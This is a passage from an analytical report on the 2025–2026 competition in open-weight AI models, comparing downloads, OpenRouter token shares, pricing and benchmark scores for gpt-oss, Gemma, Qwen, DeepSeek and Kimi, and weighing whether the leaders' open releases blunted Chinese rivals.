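Early use of gpt-oss on OpenRouter was respectable. *State of AI*, which covers the year to November 2025, reports that gpt-oss processed about 1.7 trillion tokens in under four months. Moonshot's Kimi models processed 0.9 trillion and Google's open models 0.8 trillion. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion over the whole year, more than twice gpt-oss's monthly rate.

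### Gemma

Google has published running totals for Gemma that are hard to compare with anyone else's. It claimed 100 million downloads in March 2025, 200 million that August and 400 million by April 2026. In June it claimed 150 million for Gemma 4 alone, two months after release. If these figures are right, Gemma's monthly downloads rose from about 8 million in its first year to between 20 and 25 million, and then to about 75 million.

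The June claim is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's lists, where no Gemma 4 model appears in the top ten of any size class on 23 May. If the lists are complete, the four Gemma 4 models that existed then had at most about 110 million downloads combined. Google may also be counting compressed versions or downloads from other sites, which would be reasonable. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google in 2026 up to mid-August, but that figure covers all of Google's models, including older research models.

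Developers build on Gemma more often than on gpt-oss. Gemma was the base for about 10% of new derivative models from May 2025 to March 2026, roughly level with Llama and well ahead of every other family except Qwen. It held that share while Google's old licence still applied and Google released few new models.

### Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

Alibaba told Bloomberg in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, Rai reported. Hugging Face counted about two billion for the period its summer report covered, according to theCUBE Research, which is still nearly five times Google's figure and nine times Meta's. In the same report, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, against 82,506 for all of Google's models and about 32,000 for Llama. The number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

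DeepSeek and Moonshot have far fewer downloads than Qwen. DeepSeek had 128 million cumulative downloads in January 2026, though it accounts for 47% of all downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's total at about 55 times Moonshot's, which implies some 36 million downloads for Moonshot's Kimi models. People downloaded gpt-oss far more often than Kimi, although Kimi gets more attention. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert called adoption of the newer Chinese developers' models "actually quite limited". He thought nobody could overtake Qwen overall in 2026, but he saw openings for American developers, citing gpt-oss as evidence.

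### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes a weekly chart of its most-used models. Journalists add up the Chinese and American entries and report the totals as a contest between the two countries. The September and mid-November rows below come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). The last row comes from 經濟通's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). The American total for mid-November is calculated from the weekly fall reported in the same article.

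| Week in 2026 | All tokens | Chinese models on the chart | American models on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion (48%) | 21.8 trillion (17%) |
| 16 to 22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion (53%) | 19.2 trillion (9%) |
| 23 to 29 November | 252 trillion | 165.9 trillion (66%) | 13.9 trillion (6%) |

In the last of these weeks, Chinese models on the chart handled 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out models too small to make the chart, which handled more than a quarter of the tokens. The tracker Five Badgers, which CNBC used for a December article that UA.News summarised, gave Chinese laboratories 73% of tokens and American ones 19% in the week to 3 December, a ratio of a little under four to one. These shares are consistent with OpenRouter's chart, where Chinese models had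 66% the week before, since smaller Chinese models could easily supply the rest. American laboratories appear to have about three times the share that the chart gives them, because their customers use a wider range of models.

The 19% includes closed models, so it is a poor measure of how much developers used gpt-oss or Gemma. Two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, made the chart in the last week of November. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free to use, came just behind with 4.3 trillion tokens and was the only American open model in the top ten, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. Each gpt-oss and Gemma model therefore had less than 2% of the tokens. Six weeks after its release, Meta's much larger Muse Spark Open wasn't in the top ten either.

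The Chinese lead also depends heavily on one model. An updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion tokens that week, 40% of OpenRouter's total. A change in its price, or a better model from another developer, could shift the totals quickly.

Chinese developers have gained ground on OpenRouter, according to Lambert and Brand's figures. In January 2026 they had 72.7% of the tokens that went to the most popular open models. In December they had about the same share of all tokens, including those that went to closed models.

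The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found American companies far ahead elsewhere. According to UA.News, it estimates that American models drew more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and accounted for 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. These figures mostly reflect ordinary people who use products such as ChatGPT and have no reason to think about whether a model's weights are open. Developers outside OpenRouter also still mostly buy closed models. Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform where developers host websites, in June 2026, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

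### Before and after each release

In March 2025, when Google released Gemma 3, American open models led Chinese ones by 80 million cumulative downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. By the end of July, the Chinese models were 23 million ahead, a swing of about 20 million a month. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following week. Over the next seven months or so, the Chinese lead grew by almost 60 million a month, to 428 million.

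Much of this acceleration came from overall market growth, since total downloads rose sixfold in a year. But Qwen's share also rose, from at least 40% of new derivatives in the months before gpt-oss was released to 69% in February 2026.

gpt-oss still made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been. If everyone who downloaded it would have downloaded a Chinese model instead, the gap in March 2026 would have been about 586 million. If they would all have chosen another American model, it would have been 428 million anyway. The truth is probably closer to the lower figure. During those months Llama was losing derivatives, Mistral was fading and Qwen was growing faster than ever, so OpenAI seems to have taken more users from older Western models than from Alibaba. Some people also downloaded gpt-oss alongside Qwen, to compare them or to use each for different jobs.

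gpt-oss can take clear credit for restoring an American lead in two size classes. Before it came out, the strongest American open models of 100 billion parameters or more were Llamas that few people wanted.

If Google's numbers are accurate, Gemma 4 had the largest visible jump in uptake of any American release. It came with a new licence, better scores and a wider choice of sizes, so nobody can say which of these caused the jump. Gemma 4 doesn't appear to have drawn many developers away from Qwen. The number of new Qwen derivatives stayed at roughly 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to the summer report, and Google released Gemma 4 in the middle of that period.

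Ergo, Amazon's first open model, is too new to judge.

### How four companies chose

In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company had built its customer service assistant on 13 models and relied a lot on Qwen, which he called "very good" as well as "fast and cheap". Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest closed models, but not much in the live service, because other models were quicker and cost less. gpt-oss, then two months old, was also quick and cheap, so its main disadvantage may have been that Airbnb already had something that worked.

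In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, one of its founders, said the company had tested many base models on how well they predicted text, and Kimi was the strongest. Anysphere then did a great deal of further training itself. Kimi K2.5 has about nine times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI's model had little chance of beating it. The same month, Anysphere joined Nvidia's coalition to build better American open models.

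Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, later built a model on Kimi K3. Law firms are among the most cautious customers about confidential documents, but a company that has the weights can use the model without sending those documents to Moonshot, its Chinese developer. Harvey evidently cared more about the model's strength than the developer's nationality.

DoorDash is the other well-known firm in the House committees' inquiry. The committees blamed the lack of a competitive American open model for such choices. Airbnb's case only partly supports this explanation, since it chose Qwen for a routine job that several American models could probably have done. Anysphere and Harvey fit it much better, because neither could have got the same starting point from OpenAI or Google. But Ergo and Muse Spark Open might now be good enough for a company making the same decision.

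### Why so many developers chose Chinese models

Developers usually say they want open models for control, privacy and lower cost. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists lower costs and a desire for greater control among its reasons for the rise of open AI. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says AI companies don't want to hand their core abilities to a "black box" they can't control, 龙 reports. These are good reasons to choose an open model over a closed one, but gpt-oss meets these needs as well as Qwen does.

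Model size explains more. OpenAI offered two models, neither small enough for a phone, while Alibaba has published more than 460. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined (32.8 million). Automated tests account for some of those downloads, because programmers like to test their software on the smallest model available. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Google has published small models since 2024, and Qwen3-0.6B still has about three times as many downloads as Gemma 3 1B.

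Companies like Anysphere want the most capable open model they can get to build on. OpenAI and Google offer no open model that meets this need, partly because of the limits they place on their own releases. These customers are few, so they hardly affect download counts, but they generate a lot of tokens.

Price probably matters more on OpenRouter than anywhere else. DonanımHaber attributes DeepSeek's lead partly to its low price, which more than 40 hosts compete to offer. gpt-oss is also cheap to run, so a developer choosing between the two would compare how capable each model is for its price, and DeepSeek's is a year newer.

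Licences seem to have influenced developers' choices less than the attention they get would suggest. gpt-oss has the same Apache licence as most Qwen models. Gemma kept its share of derivatives despite licence terms that lawyers disliked. Anysphere chose Moonshot's Kimi even though its licence, unlike that of gpt-oss, requires products with large revenues to display the model's name.

Irregular updates are a stronger reason. Interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after its release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to research that Hugging Face cites, so a developer that releases often stays in view. DeepSeek has done this, and on OpenRouter the October update of V4.1 Flash overtook the earlier version within weeks. Developers have kept using gpt-oss-120b for much longer than six weeks, which suggests that a good model of a scarce size can stay popular without updates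 for a while. But OpenAI hasn't built a community of people who build on the model, as Alibaba has with Qwen. Hugging Face says Qwen has become part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt, and OpenAI would have to give them a reason to change their habits.

Some developers prefer American models. Hugging Face reports that people use models most in the regions that produced them, and that Western organisations are looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models. This may be why developers have kept using gpt-oss. It also means that many of its users would never have chosen Qwen or Kimi, so OpenAI didn't need to win them back.

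## Whether the leaders' releases blunt the spoiler strategy

A leader that gives a model away might win back users, protect its profits or gain influence, and it can do one without the others. The hardest test of these releases so far came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. By then gpt-oss was almost a year old, and Google had been publishing Gemma models for more than two years.

### Kimi K3

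Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July (the 17th in Beijing) and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and accepts images and video as well as text. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its general index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59).

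The score probably overstates K3's ability. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that it was four to six months behind the best closed models and that he expected it to lose most direct contests with them, partly because Moonshot had run its own tests at maximum effort. K3 also made up answers more often than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found K3 far behind the leaders' models at hacking.

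Customers still wanted K3. Krywko reports that three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. This makes K3 an unusual spoiler, because Moonshot could have sold plenty of access to it with more chips. Other companies running K3 would mostly serve customers that Moonshot had to turn away.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as promised, under its own licence. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The larger hosts would all have to sign, which weakens the competition that normally keeps open models cheap. Few other companies can host K3, because its weights take up about 1.4 TB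 even when compressed, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot therefore kept some control over K3's price.

### The market reaction

Investors compared the launch of Kimi K3 with DeepSeek's in January 2025. On 17 July 2026 an index of Asian chipmakers fell more than 6%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost about 9%, according to Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026). InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026) reports that the American chip index fell about 10% that week. K3 came out on the Thursday, so it can't explain the whole week's loss.

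Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, said the launch had cut $314 billion from his firm's estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth. Among listed AI developers, the biggest loser was the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades as Z.AI and makes the open GLM models. Its shares fell almost 40% in two days, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Investors had thought of it as China's best open-model developer. A company that depends on having the strongest open model can lose its main selling point overnight, while a closed leader still has a better model, its products and its contracts.

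As with DeepSeek, these falls are weak evidence about the leaders' rents. Chip shares recovered after the DeepSeek scare, and the $314 billion is one firm's guess. By the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. Investors may not accept that valuation, but the attempt to raise money at it suggests OpenAI did not think its future profits had collapsed.

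### What gpt-oss and Gemma did to soften the blow

The leaders' releases seem to have done almost nothing to blunt the spoiler strategy. K3 appealed to companies that were paying for models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored a point lower on the same index and cost nearly twice as much per task. These companies want a model that can work on a large program for hours, and neither gpt-oss nor a 31-billion-parameter Gemma is good enough at that. In the worked example, only the best free model affects what a leader can charge, so an older and weaker one makes no difference once a better one is released.

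Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American start-up, had released an open model of more comparable size, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, on 15 July. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* mentions it as one of several open models making life harder for OpenAI and Anthropic. Inkling came out only a day before K3, so it wasn't a fair test of whether a strong American alternative would have helped.

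Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shareholders had no reason to sell. He didn't believe American companies would adopt Chinese open models to save on running costs. If he was right, the leaders' customers were never going to leave for Kimi, and OpenAI had none to win back from it. In that case, gpt-oss only gave those customers a cheap American option they had lacked.

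He was probably wrong about some companies. The chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, says it halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM, according to Inc. Russia. DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones, InternetUA reports. The Indian Express cites a loosely defined estimate that American businesses account for 30 to 46% of companies' use of Chinese open models through services such as OpenRouter. All of them could have used gpt-oss, which has a more generous licence and seems to have been built for work like DoorDash's easier tasks.

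### How the leaders replied

Greg Brockman of OpenAI called K3 "a pretty good model" in an interview on 21 July and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. He also said it was a "misconception" that open models are free, because running them takes large amounts of expensive computing power. He expected companies to compete on which model does a task best for the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*.

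Test results support him. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 1.7 times as much as K3 per input token and twice as much per output token, but Artificial Analysis paid only about a tenth more per task for it ($1.04 against $0.94), so Sol must have used about 35% to 45% fewer tokens. K3's much lower list prices therefore saved little on the final bill. These figures are prices rather than the companies' own costs, though, and OpenAI may have been accepting a thinner margin than Moonshot.

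Sam Altman signalled a price war on 15 July, the day before the K3 launch, so K3 didn't start the price cuts, though it may have sped them up. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, says OpenAI was considering cutting its flagship's price by 75% to counter Claude's gains and cheap Chinese models. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 不靠最贵的模型卖钱了*. TMTPost also reported that OpenAI now advised customers against using its most expensive model when they didn't need it.

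At the end of September OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's token prices.

The table gives standard prices per million tokens. The July figures come from The Decoder, and the price of Fable 5.1 comes from Inc. Russia. The prices of the latest OpenAI models come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's price is calculated from the 20% cut OpenAI made when it replaced the model.

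| Model | When the price applied | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Until K3 | Open | $0.95 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Closed | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Closed | $5 | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Closed | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | Closed | $10 | $50 |
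| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Open | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Closed | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Closed | $2 | $10 |

### Users

The case for a counter-release is strongest here. A good American model that is free and permissively licensed takes downloads and derivatives that would otherwise go to Qwen or Kimi, and it gives cautious companies a model they are willing to run. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells subscriptions and access, and a free substitute from OpenAI should limit what it can charge.

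gpt-oss did win users, and became the most downloaded model in two size classes, but Chinese models' share of downloads and hosted tokens went on rising. Google's numbers are larger. In August 2026 Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Google had claimed 400 million when it launched Gemma 4 in early April, so it was adding about 130 million a month. Hugging Face's count for all of Google's models is too low to account for that, so at least 180 million of the new Gemma downloads must have come from other sites or from some wider way of counting.

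Even if the billion figure is right, it mostly reflects demand for models that run on phones, laptops and single chips. Google has earned a large place in that market, but it is much less clear that it took those users from anyone, because developers kept producing Qwen derivatives at the same rate after Gemma 4 came out.

gpt-oss doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's finances. Moonshot charged more than three times as much for K3 as for K2.6 and still had more customers than it could handle. It then told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi cites.

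The leading firms' releases weaken the spoiler strategy among people who want a small or medium-sized model, but do little to weaken it among companies that want the strongest open model available, where Kimi and DeepSeek are winning.

### Rents

A second free model can't restore the rents that the first one destroyed. In the worked example, it either makes no difference or lowers the leader's price further.

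The 2026 prices show what a strong open model does to rents, and they fit the pattern that a successful spoiler should produce. Prices fell for models near the open model's level but not for better ones. K3 roughly matched Opus 4.8 and came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven weeks later OpenAI was selling a newer generation of Sol for 60% less per input token and 67% less per output token. Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output for Fable 5 in July, and the same for Fable 5.1 in October. OpenAI's best model became more expensive, going from $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

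But K3 was only one cause of the fall in mid-tier prices. Gulf News presents GPT-6.1 Sol as a move in OpenAI's price war with Anthropic and doesn't mention Moonshot. The later cut to Astra's price looks even more like competition between leaders. Mynavi News reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price and that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it on some programming tests. The leaders could compete away one another's excess profits. Falling running costs would also have allowed some price cuts even without competition.

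There is no sign in these prices of an effect from gpt-oss or Gemma. An effect would be hard to detect anyway, because OpenAI and Google each released models much less capable than their flagships, and closed models at that level had been getting cheaper for years.

Lower prices don't necessarily reduce a leader's income. Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between January and mid-November 2026, so a leader whose share had halved would still have earned nearly four times as much there in mid-November as in January.

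The leaders can lose most of the token traffic and still keep a large part of the revenue, because closed models cost more per token. American models handled about 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December. In 2025 closed models there cost about eight times as much per token as open ones. If that ratio still held, and all the American tokens went to closed models, American firms would have collected about two-thirds of the revenue. With a ratio of four they would have collected a little under half. The real figure isn't public.

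#### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has never published a competing open model, yet it grew faster than OpenAI and overtook it in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Gulf News and NDTV. This suggests that counter-releases do little to protect rents, since otherwise Anthropic should have suffered more than OpenAI from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

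This counts against the idea that a leader needs an open model to defend its income, but it's much weaker evidence that gpt-oss hurt OpenAI. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay heavily for the programming work Claude is known for, while OpenAI runs a consumer service with 1.2 billion weekly users. Even with better data, the gap between the two firms' revenues couldn't measure the effect of gpt-oss, because a free model from OpenAI affects Anthropic too. It lowers the price ceiling for both firms, and if it draws developers away from Qwen, Anthropic gets some of the benefit.

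K3 came out after the quarter ended, so the quarter's results are limited evidence of its effect. NDTV cites reports that Anthropic expected annual recurring revenue of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in July. The OpenAI figure is hard to believe as it stands, because the company's second-quarter revenue works out to about $27 billion a year. If either figure is roughly right, though, demand for closed models was growing very quickly while Chinese open models were at their most competitive.

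OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $12.3 billion, including stock-based pay, nearly twice its revenue. Most of that must come from spending on research, staff and computing power, but a company losing money at that rate is less able to give products away.

### Whether a cheap closed model is the better answer

OpenAI responded to DeepSeek R1 with an open model, but to K3 with cheaper closed ones. Its safety rules partly explain the change, since they would have stopped it from releasing an open model near K3's strength. But a cheap closed model also has commercial advantages, because OpenAI gets paid for every token and keeps control of the model.

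It can also make use of Brockman's point about running costs. If a host charges $1.00 for a typical task with an open model, and OpenAI can do the task equally well at a cost of $0.60, OpenAI can match the host's price and keep $0.40. If it published its model, hosts would compete the price down towards $0.60 and OpenAI would keep nothing. A leader without that efficiency advantage can't do this, because it would lose money on every task.

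The best evidence that a closed model can blunt the spoiler strategy is Moonshot's price cut. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10 on 29 September. On 23 October Moonshot launched a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the same price, a third less than it had charged for K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes the match. The matching price suggests that Moonshot no longer sets the price ceiling alone, though it may have had other reasons for the cut, including competition from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot had more than tripled its prices when the open gpt-oss had been available for almost a year, but it cut them 24 days after the closed GPT-6.1 Sol launched.

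This approach costs OpenAI sales of its flagship. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of changes to existing code, at about a fifth of the cost per task. Many programmers will choose the cheaper model. Cutting the output price from $30 to $10 also means that OpenAI must sell three times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, and even more to earn the same profit, because each token costs money to produce.

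Running costs are a reason for a leading firm to sell a cheaper model, even where it would have little use for one under Johnson and Myatt's theory. On Artificial Analysis's latest index, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task and Sol cost $1.01, and few customers would pay the extra $3 for routine work.

gpt-oss and Gemma are still the better answer for customers who must keep their data in-house. Since most of them were never going to buy tokens from a leader, serving them costs the leaders little.

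### Whether rivals slowed down

The evidence doesn't suggest that gpt-oss discouraged the Chinese developers it was aimed at or provoked them into publishing something stronger. Thezvi notes that, on a preliminary estimate, K3 sits exactly on the trend line Chinese models had been following on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Either effect should have bent that line a little, though one point isn't enough to detect a small effect.

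Competition with one another gave Chinese developers enough reason to keep releasing models, whatever OpenAI did. Alibaba previewed its new flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, on the Monday after the K3 launch and called it second only to Fable 5. Investors expected MiniMax to follow with an update. In a market where a developer's main competitor can lose two-fifths of its value in two days, the developer is unlikely to pay much attention to a year-old American model.

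Moonshot has since escalated with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis gave 55 points in October, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) expected it to become the strongest open model as soon as its weights were out. Moonshot published them in early November, which let companies download a model that scored higher than OpenAI's flagship for the first time.

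OpenAI responded on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points more than its predecessor on the same version. Artificial Analysis had revised its tests since K3.1 Pro scored 55, which raised the old Astra's score from 53 to 57 without any change to the model, so the 62 and the 55 are not comparable. K3.1 Pro had been ahead of OpenAI's best model for 25 days. Releasing a better flagship did more for OpenAI's position than any open model could have.

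Moonshot has also become less of a spoiler. It raised its prices steeply with K3, restricted large hosts, and sold access to K3 for 11 days and K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing their weights. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares and has to show investors revenue, so it will probably lengthen that head start.

Beijing could also restrain these releases. Inc. Russia reports that since 16 October China has required developers to register some AI technology, including open-weight models, before exporting it. The rule doesn't apply to weights published earlier, and in October it was unclear whether K3.1 Pro would be covered. Moonshot published on schedule, so registration hasn't yet proved much of an obstacle. If officials began refusing registrations, they would do more to blunt the spoiler strategy than OpenAI or Google has.

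### Influence

OpenAI wanted the world to build on American models, but K3 made China's claim to lead in open AI much more credible. In the same week, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai, and he could point to a Chinese model that had just alarmed Wall Street. OpenAI and Google had nothing comparable. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American firms risk losing ground if Chinese models become the easiest to adopt, and called it "a mistake to give up on open weight".

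In the United States, gpt-oss seems to have improved OpenAI's standing somewhat. When people in Washington began to talk about banning Chinese models, OpenAI could issue a statement about "democratising access to AI" and sign the industry's letter as a company with a widely used open model of its own. Anthropic, which had not released one, became what Axios called "the industry's clearest public skeptic" of advanced open models. But OpenAI's goodwill was fragile. At about the same time, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, was arguing that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism".

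A company's technical influence depends only loosely on whether it releases free models. Willison tried K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's servers with a command he had written for any service that uses OpenAI's interface. Moonshot accepts requests in OpenAI's format because so many programs already use it, and OpenAI established that format by selling closed models. A developer who switches from GPT to Kimi still uses the format OpenAI designed.

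Moonshot's release could also help Chinese hardware become a standard. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on two lines of its AI systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A government that can't buy enough Nvidia chips, or doesn't want to depend on them, could run one of the world's best open models on Chinese machines. gpt-oss and Gemma may keep some developers in such countries used to American models, but they offer little to a government that wants a model as strong as K3.1 Pro.

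## How much the releases add to the spread of AI capabilities

An open release gives people a new ability only if it beats every open model they could already run on their hardware. A cloud company can run a Chinese model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a weaker one from OpenAI adds nothing for it. Someone with a laptop or a single accelerator can't run a model that large, so a smaller release may be the best they have had. By this standard, gpt-oss helped people with modest hardware and hardly anyone else. Gemma 4 31B added little for anyone, except when measured by the test Google prefers.

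### The best open model before and after each release

Artificial Analysis often revises the mix of tests behind its Intelligence Index, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in April 2026 but scores 4 on the current version, where the median for similar models is 10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*.

The day after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 64 points, DeepSeek's updated R1 59, gpt-oss-120b 58 and gpt-oss-20b 48. Qwen3-235B therefore remained the best freely available model. The analysis also called gpt-oss-120b the most capable model that ran on one 80 GB Nvidia chip, and gpt-oss-20b the most capable on a consumer graphics card, but it gave no scores for the previous leaders in those categories.

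Later scores from Artificial Analysis allow a rough estimate of those gains. The firm's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), from April, scores Qwen3-235B at 30 and gpt-oss-20b at about 24. Two websites that copy the firm's data give scores for other models. Design for Online lists gpt-oss-120b at 33, though it doesn't name the version of the index, and Dataconomy lists GLM-4.5-Air, which Zhipu released a week before gpt-oss, at 23. Gemma 3 27B scored 10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026).

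At four bits per parameter, a model needs half a gigabyte per billion parameters, plus some working memory. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters, so it needs about 53 GB and fits on an 80 GB chip. Gemma 3 27B needs 13.5 GB and barely fits in 16 GB. Other models of those sizes may have been better, so the gains the table shows for gpt-oss are upper limits.

| Release | Computer | Best scored open model the day before | Best open model the day after | Gain |
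|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | Any | Qwen3-235B, 30 | gpt-oss-120b, 33 | At most 3 (0 on the 2025 index) |
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | 80 GB | GLM-4.5-Air, 23 | gpt-oss-120b, 33 | At most 10 |
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | 16 GB | Gemma 3 27B, 10 | gpt-oss-20b, 24 | At most 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2 April 2026 | Any | GLM-5, 47 to 51 | GLM-5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2 April 2026 | 80 GB | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 | Qwen3.5 27B | 0 |
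| Gemma 4 31B, 2 April 2026 | 16 GB | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 | Qwen3.5 27B | 0 |

gpt-oss-120b was six points behind Qwen3-235B in August 2025 and about three ahead in 2026, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) used a revised index that includes command-line work and simulated customer service, and already described OpenAI as leading the open models. On Epoch AI's separate index, Qwen3-235B is still five points ahead, 145.8 to 140.8, with wide margins of error on both. gpt-oss-120b probably matched the best open models of its day without clearly beating them.

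The gain for owners of a single 80 GB chip is more convincing. gpt-oss-120b also beat GLM-4.5-Air on Artificial Analysis's separate scores for mathematics (93 to 81) and coding (29 to 24), so its lead didn't come from one subject. But a ten-point lead is small compared with the recent pace of progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open score rose from 22 to 54 in the year to the end of April 2026, or nearly three points a month. At that pace, gpt-oss put people with one large chip at most about four months ahead, and people with 16 GB at most about five.

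Neither lead lasted. By April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B had 42 points and ran on the same hardware as gpt-oss-120b. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's next model of that size had matched OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind open models dozens of times larger.

Gemma 4 31B never led the open models. GLM-5 ranked first among them when it came out in February, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5 presumably scored between 47, the score of Kimi K2.5, and 51, which GLM-5's successor reached a few days after the Gemma release. Among models for a single chip, Qwen3.5 27B scored three points higher than Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 31B hardly fits in 16 GB of memory, since its compressed weights alone need more than 15 GB.

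The index may slightly understate Gemma's usefulness. Artificial Analysis attributes the three-point gap mainly to Gemma's weaker agentic work. Gemma tied with Qwen on graduate-level science questions and did slightly better at scientific programming. It also generated 39 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with Qwen's 98 million. On a slow home computer, the extra tokens could make Qwen's answers take too long for users to wait.

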